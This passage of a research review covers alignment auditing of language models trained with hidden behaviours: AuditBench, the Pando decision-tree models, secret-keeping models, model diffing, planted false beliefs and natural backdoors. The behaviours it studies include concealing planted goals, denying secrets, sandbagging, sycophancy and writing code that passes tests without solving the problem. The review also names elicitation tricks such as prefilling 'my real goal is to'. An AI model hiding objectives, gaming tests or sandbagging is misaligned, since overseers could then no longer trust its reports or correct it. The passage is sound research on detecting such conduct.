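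They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An automated attacker got a language model playing PRISM-4 to confess, and another language model rewrote those answers to remove anything revealing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models trained on the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), they also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

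In the version released in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often models confessed on prompts they had not seen in training. Before KTO training against confession, the rate was about 51% for models planted with documents and 9% for models planted with conversations. Afterward, it was about 2% and 1%.

The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings down to at most ten guesses. It investigates each model 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool.

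Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text out of the model:

- **Prefilling** lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply, such as "my real goal is to", which the model then continues.
- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Text completion** makes the model continue a piece of raw text with no conversation around it.

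Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. A fourth black-box tool gives the agent summaries and transcripts from Petri, an open-source program that holds probing conversations with a model.

The five white-box tools are sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction. The logit lens shows which words are already likely at the middle layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

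### Which tools helped

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and without scaffolding they did no better than chat alone. Chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion.

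The gains also came mostly from models planted with documents. On these, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the models were trained with SFT and 82.6% when they were trained with KTO. All four groups of models are the same size, so the overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models planted with conversations. A likely reason is that the documents are raw text, so a model that continues raw text may reproduce what it read about its own behaviour.

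White-box tools helped only on the easiest group, the models planted with documents and trained with SFT. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models planted with conversations and trained with SFT. They lowered the success rate on the KTO models by 3.5 points for those planted with documents and 3.8 points for those planted with conversations.

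Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which was planted with conversations and trained with KTO. In that group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Small differences between tools' scores mean little, because the 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. A tool that made the agent find one more behaviour every time would raise the overall score by about 7 points.

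### When the evidence does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A language model judged whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model trained with documents and SFT to express scepticism whenever someone discusses specific AI regulations. The agent named this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active latents for AI governance and criticism of government and so led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 each for scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

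In another case, the agent had relevant evidence but could not interpret it. The model writes code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to this behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

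The agent also underused tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours that had been planted using documents, but with the plain version the agent succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of good inputs or keep calling the tool.

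Other tools led the agent away from questions it would otherwise have asked. With Petri summaries, it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering was also misleading, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

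*How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that success also depends on how much a model reveals about its planted bias. The study planted biases about race, gender or age in models for clinical use and measured how often each model's written reasoning mentioned its bias. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of an auditing agent that used only black-box tools. A high success rate may therefore be due to models that often mention their biases rather than to the auditor's skill.

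Better agents could close part of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. The ranking of tools might change too, since a stronger agent could use evidence that Haiku 4.5 overlooked.

### How strict is the scoring?

Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because nine wrong ones carry no penalty. The agent's instructions also rule out some answers (such as ordinary refusals) and encourage it to submit close to ten guesses if it has enough evidence.

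The agent also knows that a behaviour has been planted, whereas in a real audit there might be nothing to find. In the sandbagging game, three of the five models were benign, and the blue team wrongly suspected all three at first. *AuditBench* has no benign models, so its success rates don't measure false alarms.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that false alarms could be common. It used a language model as an auditor to look for hidden behaviours in the answers of *AuditBench* models and of the original Llama model, which has no planted behaviour. The auditor correctly reported no hidden behaviour in Llama only 49% of the time with one prompt and 53% with another. Most of the false reports described vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model.

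None of the 13 configurations tests how well an agent could do without access to the model. A list of ten common concerns about AI would probably include flattery and perhaps emotional manipulation, both among the 14 behaviours. Scoring such a list would show how much of the 35.5% comes from investigating the model.

The instructions for the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, require a guess to strongly imply the true behaviour and rule out vague observations. Scores depend heavily on this threshold, because auditors often find the topic of a behaviour but not the details. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* therefore grades partial and exact matches separately. The auditor also examined student models trained on the outputs of the *AuditBench* models. It typically recognised that a student promoted animal welfare, but missed that the planted behaviour was to withhold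 information from people who might harm animals.

The scoring is too harsh in one respect, because the judge counts it as a miss when an agent reports a real problem that wasn't planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had, and fine-tuning added new ones. Some of the retrained models made up details they had no information about, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4.

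The planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. Sheshadri and colleagues required only that each model show its behaviour more often than the original model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter test in advance for 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. Each had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to relevant prompts and exceed the original model's rate by at least 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An agent could fail on a weak model because the behaviour rarely appears. The main results come from the Llama models, which may show their behaviours more often.

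### Corrections and newer tools

The scores above come from a corrected version of *AuditBench*. After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for unplanted behaviours and found that some models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost always with KTO models.

The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained the KTO models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The success rate for chat alone changed little, from about 37% to 35.5%.

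Newer tools have done better, but some of the comparisons use older scores. Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours. They then trained an introspection adapter, a single small set of extra weights that makes each of these models describe its own behaviour. Researchers can attach the same adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same original model.

An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But scaffolded text completion now scores 58.0%, so most of the adapter's lead may be gone. A fair comparison would test both on the corrected models.

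Better steering can also reverse one of the original results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a different honesty direction and applied it differently. On the models planted with documents, the agent succeeded in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 35–39% with the original honesty steering and 42–44% without steering. The original honesty steering therefore did poorly at least partly because of how it was built. The new score is about the same as scaffolded text completion's on the same models, but it does not cover the harder models planted with conversations.

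As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, it is also unclear whether tools that help in auditing games would help with behaviours that arise naturally.

### From behaviours to the objective

Most *AuditBench* behaviours are specific habits, so an agent can succeed without finding a deeper objective. The model that exploits reward models is a better test of whether a deeper objective can be found. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to a replicated version of this model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 was a behaviour that the model had not practised in training. But none of the answers stated that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models, the objective behind all these behaviours.

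The adapter's results on the two sandbagging models were similarly partial. Its responses described some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that do not sandbag. The higher rate is a useful warning sign, but the responses did not identify what either model was doing.

Natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to describe activations in words, seem to work better than earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an agent using them found the root cause in the reward-model game without seeing the training data, which agents with the earlier tools had not managed. The paper cautions that the language model writing the descriptions can infer things that aren't in the activations. An auditor would therefore need to check the descriptions in other ways, such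 as steering the audited model or, where possible, inspecting its training data.

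## Do white-box methods beat black-box methods in a fair comparison?

Some white-box methods beat black-box methods, but usually by a small margin. White-box methods read or change a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. In the most controlled comparison so far, most white-box methods did no better than a baseline that was given only ten examples of the model's decisions.

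A comparison is unfair if plain questioning would have revealed the planted behaviour anyway, or if the tools get different inputs or budgets. In *AuditBench*, for example, Petri had a large budget for probing conversations, while the agent got sparse autoencoder results for only a fixed set of 50 prompts.

A tool can also get the answer from the prompt rather than from the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined tools that describe activations in words, and found that a method with no access to the model's internals also did well on a task commonly used to test these tools. The descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than in the model under study.

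### How Pando controls what a model reveals

*Pando* trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following a hidden decision tree. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten labelled fields, five with two possible values and five numerical. For a car, the fields include condition, colour and price. Each tree uses one to four of these fields.

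The team varied what the models learned to say about their decisions:

- **True explanation:** the model gives its decision and the real reason, such as "no, because oversight = High".
- **No explanation:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- **False explanation:** the model gives the right decision but a reason taken from a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one.

Every method uses the same ten inputs, along with the model's decisions on them, to predict the model's decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from the examples, and GPT-4.1 applies it. The baseline uses only the examples, while each of the other methods adds one kind of information about the ten inputs, such as the output of a sparse autoencoder. The main black-box method is prefilling the model's response with its decision and the word "because".

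The team also proved a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much W adds to what someone who already knows D, V and X can learn about Y. The gain is zero if W adds no information, and at most 10 percentage points if it adds 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits). This limit applies only to ideal predictors. A real investigator may benefit from a tool that adds no information but makes the existing evidence easier to use.

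### Scoring a two-level tree

Suppose a model buys used cars that cost less than $40,000 and new cars that cost less than $70,000. Its decision tree splits on condition first and then on price. The table compares two rules that an investigator might infer, using 90 made-up held-out cars.

| Car | Number | Model's decision | Rule A: price below $40,000 | Rule B: new, or price below $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
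| Used, below $40,000 | 17 | yes | yes | yes |
| Used, $40,000 or more | 28 | no | no | no |
| New, below $40,000 | 17 | yes | yes | yes |
| New, $40,000 to $69,999 | 14 | yes | **no** | yes |
| New, $70,000 or more | 14 | no | no | **yes** |

Each rule is wrong about 14 cars, so each has an accuracy of 76 ÷ 90, or 84%. But only Rule B includes both fields that matter. *Pando* therefore has a second score, field F1, which compares the fields in the inferred rule with those that affect the model's decisions. Rule A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, and Rule B has an F1 of 1. A tool that told the investigator to consider the condition field could improve the field score without improving the predictions.

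### Which methods helped

The table shows accuracy on the held-out decisions in percent, averaged over 240 models for each type of explanation.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
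| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote of random trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Prefilling did best when models explained themselves truthfully, but it did worse than the baseline when their explanations were false, because the investigator tended to believe them.

The two gradient methods were the only white-box methods that clearly helped. They estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" depends on each word, then add up the estimates for the words in each field. Relevance patching uses a modified version of the gradient calculation. When explanations were absent or false, the two methods beat the baseline by about 3 to 5 points. No other white-box method beat the baseline by more than half a point.

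The last row of the table makes even these gains less impressive. It gives the results of a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and lets the rest vote. It came within 2.6 points of relevance patching on models with no explanation, and within 0.2 points on models with false explanations. The program has an advantage because it assumes that the rule is a tree. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the examples, so better use of them might have closed some of the gap.

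Relevance patching has a clearer lead on identifying the right fields. On models with no explanation, its field F1 was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for the baseline. For trees with four levels, it led the baseline by 22.7 points on field F1 but by only 3.6 on accuracy. Such a tree contains 15 questions, and ten examples are too few to work out all the thresholds even when the fields are known.

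The team also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to improve on these methods. It tried 78 variants, and the best one reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. The gains came mainly from better prompts and better use of attribution scores, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### What the tools were reading

One of the models buys a car whenever the car is used. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price at 6.82, with colour last at 0.91. The sparse autoencoder had active latents for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. These latents describe the input correctly, but they could also be active in a model that ignores the brand.

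To measure this more generally, the team calculated how strongly each method scored the five two-valued fields across 80 car models. It then calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the field was in the model's tree.

| Method | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether it is in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
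| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoders (three versions) | 0.5–32.9% | 0.1–2.1% |

The team concludes that most of the tools show what a model represents rather than what it acts on. Every model in the car task has to read that the car is a used BMW, but only some base their decision on it.

*Would this change your answer?* found a similar gap for behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's outputs stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

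The *Pando* results for sparse autoencoders are less conclusive than they look from the percentages. The team scored a field by adding up the activations of latents whose written descriptions mentioned it, so poor descriptions could hide the signal even if the latents tracked the decision. They also used tools built for the original model without adapting them to the fine-tuned models. Mixing general text into the models' training, which might have kept them closer to the original, did not help. But when *How to train your model organism* retrained 80 of the models, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability.

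The design also favours attribution, because each field corresponds to particular words. A real model's decision might depend on something spread over a whole conversation, such as the user's apparent expertise. Adding up scores word by word would be less informative in that case. The gains from attribution are therefore less likely to carry over to real audits than the failures of the other tools, at least when auditors use those tools off the shelf.

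White-box methods also have uses beyond predicting decisions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a threat that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Black-box testing can show that the threat works, but not which components failed or how to repair them.

### Secrets a model was trained to keep

Black-box methods did much better against models that hide a specific piece of information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding, without revealing what it says. A third answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

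A small language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange with the audited model and the output of one tool, so only the tool's information differed between methods. The table shows the auditor's scores when the exchange was a direct request for the secret. The scores for the word and the gender are success rates in percent. The score for the instruction is the similarity, out of 100, between the real instruction and the best of five guesses.

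| Tool | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Similarity of activations to words | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder, descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Prefilling | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Writing the user's next message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The most effective methods for all three secrets were prefilling with words such as "My secret is:" and writing the user's message. The hidden instruction was a fairly easy target, though, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

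The table may be unfair to white-box methods, because a model can refuse a direct request without using its secret, which may leave little to find in its activations. When the auditor saw the model's response to a request for a hint, it guessed the secret word 42% of the time without a tool and about 85% of the time with the best white-box tools. The same tools lowered its success rate when applied to the original model, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. An auditor can choose the prompts, so white-box methods had the advantage on this secret. Cywiński and colleagues got better results from black-box methods, though, by asking for the word in another language.

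Even this advantage depends on the training data. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools looked unrealistically good on the secret-word models, which had been trained without any unrelated conversations. The researchers then added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data and repeated the tests.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose secrets were not planted for a test. The models are trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. Simple prompt changes worked well, such as showing the model 16 truthful answers first or having it continue plain text with no chat format. So did fine-tuning on general honesty data. They found no evidence that sparse autoencoders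 helped. Having the model write the user's next message, the best method on the planted secrets, made the answers less honest than the baseline.

### Finding differences between two models

Model diffing usually compares the internals of two related models to find out what one of them has learned. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers. They collected answers from both models to the same 1,000 real user prompts. The simpler method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's answers.

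The comparison therefore tests whether a sparse autoencoder is a better way to read text, not whether access to the two models' internals helps. Kempf and colleagues checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, and the two methods were about equally accurate. The simpler method's descriptions were more abstract. For example, when one version of Google's Gemini used more tables than another, the simpler method reported more tables, while the sparse autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

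Both methods detected a planted tendency to give risky financial advice. But neither detected that a model had been trained to treat its user as female. Instead, they reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, because few of the prompts could have elicited it.

Cywiński and colleagues had studied the same kind of model. In their study, descriptions from a sparse autoencoder applied to the model's activations raised the auditor's success rate from about 52% to 85% on everyday questions about health and fitness. Their auditor only had to identify the user's gender from two options, which is far easier than searching for an unknown difference. Still, the model's activations revealed an assumption that its answers rarely did, and white-box access should help most in cases like this.

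## How do planted behaviours differ from those that arise in ordinary training?

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a single behaviour leaves strong traces in its activations, can harm its other abilities and sometimes makes it repeat its training data. Ordinary chat training seems to leave no comparable trace. But planted facts can behave much like facts that a model learned normally, as long as they are plausible. Nobody seems to have run the same method on a planted behaviour and a similar unplanned one in language models, which would be the most direct comparison.

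### Traces in unrelated text

A planted behaviour can show up in a model's activations even while the model reads something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by comparing fine-tuned models with the models they started from:

1. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
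2. At each of the five positions, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts.
3. They translated each average difference into words.
4. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests, to see how the answers changed.

The third step uses a prompt that makes the model repeat words. The prompt lists a few words, each followed by a copy of itself, and ends with an unfinished pair. The researchers insert the difference at that point, and the words the model is most likely to write next suggest what the difference represents.

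One of the models had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words for its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's reply included "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

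The team tested 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six concealed a secret word and one preferred cats. Depending on the kind of model, 20–80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position were related to the fine-tuning.

An AI agent then had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a judge graded its description from 1 to 5. Some agents saw the words and the altered answers. The others could only send prompts to the two models and compare the replies.

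| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to get. If a model had learned false facts about rising productivity at Mercedes, the answer "business strategy" would be enough. The agent therefore usually identified the topic of the training, but much less often what the model had been taught.

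The traces also remained detectable when the raw pretrained model replaced the chat model in the comparison. This test was harder because the difference then included everything the developer's chat training had changed, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along the difference:

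h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the average difference. If δ pointed along the first dimension, for example, the formula would take the first number from the original model and all the others from the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model has overfitted, this replacement should make its predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In a Gemma model, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, but the effect on ordinary text was no larger than when the team replaced other directions.

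The same method found no clear trace of ordinary chat training in three models. This contrast may be partly because words about cakes are easy to recognise, while no particular words mark chat training. The team also didn't have the developers' real chat data to compare against.

Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret biomedical, food and remote-sensing images fall between planted and ordinary training, because each was trained on a particular topic. Their training examples varied more than those of the planted models and left much weaker traces, though the agent could still describe the training in some cases.

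A white-box tool can therefore do well on a planted model by detecting the topic of the model's training data. A behaviour learned from varied data might not leave that clue. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, although *How to train your model organism* recommends against mixing in chat data by default.

### A difference of kind or of degree

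Cloud and Slocum (2025) argue more broadly in *Narrow finetuning is different* that training on one narrow kind of data differs in three ways from the training that AI companies use.

First, narrow training corrects the model on only one kind of input, so its behaviour on other inputs can drift. This may be why some models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in general. Second, the concepts in the training data become too prominent. Slocum noticed this while planting false facts to build auditing tests. The models brought up the facts in conversations barely related to them, which made the audits too easy. Third, Cloud and Slocum suspect that a change of context disrupts narrowly trained behaviour more easily.

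Sandbagging may be more fragile, and so easier to unlock, when it comes from fine-tuning than when it is part of training from the start. A researcher who had worked on password-locked models suspected this and, in a reply to Cloud and Slocum, described a toy experiment that supported it. The researcher guessed that the published results understate the number of examples needed to unlock a model by a factor of 2 to 10, but not by more than 100. Even with that correction, a model like Cedar, which needed only one correct answer, would probably not take many examples to unlock.

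Another commenter objected that all training after pretraining is narrow, and that the same problems appear in the most advanced commercial models. The reply was that narrowness is a matter of degree, and researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. The image model results fit this reply, since those models had more varied data and weaker traces.

Cloud and Slocum also give reasons not to dismiss narrow experiments. Some deployed models are narrowly fine-tuned, for example by OpenAI's customers. A future model's tendency to scheme might also be unusually prominent and fragile, and a planted version with those properties would then be realistic. For other cases, they suggest adding the narrow data to a broader training set and checking whether the result still holds.

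### Damage and leaked training data

Planting a behaviour can also harm the rest of the model, and researchers seldom check for this. *How to train your model organism* lists 11 earlier projects that trained such models. All of them measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four clearly reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

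Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested three groups of models: *AuditBench* models, models trained to play characters (such as a poetic one), and models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data. Most did well on a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less accurately than the original models. Most also scored much lower on a measure of how consistent their preferences were. No model came close to its original on every test.

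Some of the damage was easy to see. The smaller *AuditBench* models are modified versions of Qwen3 14B, which writes its reasoning in a marked thinking block before it answers. In the version trained to defer to users, the share of responses with a correct thinking block fell from 100% to 56%. Some blocks contained stray fragments of Russian or Chinese, and other responses had no proper block at all.

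The models also leaked their training data. In the documents that plant some *AuditBench* behaviours, the fictional PRISM-4 comes from a laboratory called Nexus. When Arcadia Alignment ran the document-trained Qwen models without telling them to play PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584 responses still mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. For example, when asked what had inspired a book's author, the flattery model cited PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personalised praise, which gives away the planted behaviour.

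In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the planted behaviour as fact. By these figures, about 3% of all responses revealed the behaviour unprompted, so an auditor who sent 100 similar prompts could expect about three such responses without asking a relevant question. A model that had picked up a bad habit in ordinary training would have no documents describing that habit to repeat.

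One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that a formatting choice probably explains the broken thinking blocks. The team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template that had no thinking tags. The developer added that the main *AuditBench* results come from the Llama models. This is a good explanation for the thinking blocks, but not for the leaks. Scaffolded text completion also worked far better on the document-trained Llama models than on those trained on conversations, as expected if the Llama models leak too.

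Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak, because predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, the losses on the knowledge test were small, and a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought the models were still about as good at being assistants as before, but that their planted behaviours were too prominent for testing auditors. That prominence would matter little to someone studying how a model takes on a character.

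*Three types of model organism* makes a similar distinction. Researchers build some models as a worst case, to find out how hard a problem such as eliciting hidden goals could get, and these need not be realistic. They build others to show what real models would do, and these must be realistic but need not be difficult. Models with leaks and strong traces are poorly suited to either purpose in auditing, because they are both unrealistic and too easy.

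Damage can also make a test harder. *How to train your model organism* examined 80 of the *Pando* models. Their conversation scores averaged 86% of the original model's, and a judge could tell their worked solutions to maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking for reasons is bound to fail with the models that learned to answer only "yes" or "no", which makes black-box methods look worse than they would on an undamaged model. The logit lens's gains on the retrained *Pando* models suggest that damage may hold back white-box tools too. Narrow training can therefore inflate white-box tools' scores by leaving traces or lower them by damaging the model, and the size of either effect is unknown for most published scores.

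### How deeply models hold planted facts

Synthetic documents plant a behaviour by teaching the model that certain claims are true, so it matters whether the model treats those claims as it treats other facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about it, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. They then tested whether the model applied the fact, defended it and represented it as true.

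One planted fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To see whether the models applied it, the team asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature. The models' answers generally fitted the planted facts.

The models also kept to most of the planted facts when challenged. The researchers warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense, but this only slightly reduced its agreement with the planted facts. The models often held their position through four rounds of debate with another language model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. When the researchers put a false fact in the prompt instead of training on it, the model used the fact but often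 abandoned it when challenged.

Planted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were much weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

The team also examined the activations with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, which classified most of the planted falsehoods as true. A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false facts and 20 true ones planted in the same way. The team trained new probes to separate false statements from true ones, then tested each on a subject left out of its training. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

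This success is partly due to the choice of facts. The team picked surprising real events from after the training data ended, so the model already gave the false versions, in which the events never happened, a high probability before any facts were planted. However, a probe that detects a planted fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. One probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

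*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises the more basic concern that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing a believer. It suggests planting harmful beliefs, since a model might refuse to role-play them, but describes this as only a slight improvement.

The results of Slocum and colleagues are moderately encouraging for auditing, since a planted fact can influence behaviour far beyond the documents used to plant it. But a fact that acts like a belief can still be detectable. The cake-baking fact, for example, left readable traces in the activation differences when researchers planted it without mixing in ordinary text. The experiments also covered only isolated facts, while a hidden objective involves values and plans too.

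### One method on planted and unplanned behaviour

The closest work to a direct comparison comes from backdoor detection. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for "natural" backdoors, the unplanted kind that caused false alarms in the TrojAI contests. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, mostly image or text classifiers, and found at least one natural backdoor in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of test images to the same wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the rating of 90% of them.

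Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 natural ones in the 56 models, while the team's own detector found 315. The best existing scanner therefore found about a fifth as many, and possibly a smaller share of all the natural backdoors, since their total number is unknown.

This is good evidence that success on planted backdoors may not carry over to natural ones, but the comparison is not quite fair. The team designed its detector around the kinds of natural backdoor it expected, while the older scanners were built for a different task. A natural trigger is also a weakness that an attacker can exploit, which is very different from a hidden objective in a language model.

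Among language models, the Chinese models trained to censor political topics come nearest to having a known behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Casademunt and colleagues used them to test methods that other researchers had evaluated on models deliberately trained to lie or keep secrets. Only some of the methods for eliciting the truth also worked on the censored models. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false detected lies almost as well as asking an uncensored model. But the developers trained these models to censor on purpose, so the behaviour was deliberate even though the people testing the methods did not plan it.

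Using real behaviour also makes the correct answers less certain. Casademunt and colleagues had to build their own answer key of more than 1,500 facts, taken from an uncensored model and checked with another. The choice of questions mattered too. They preferred questions that the censored models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely. For questions that the models always refuse, they expected the best method to be one that removes refusals by editing the weights.

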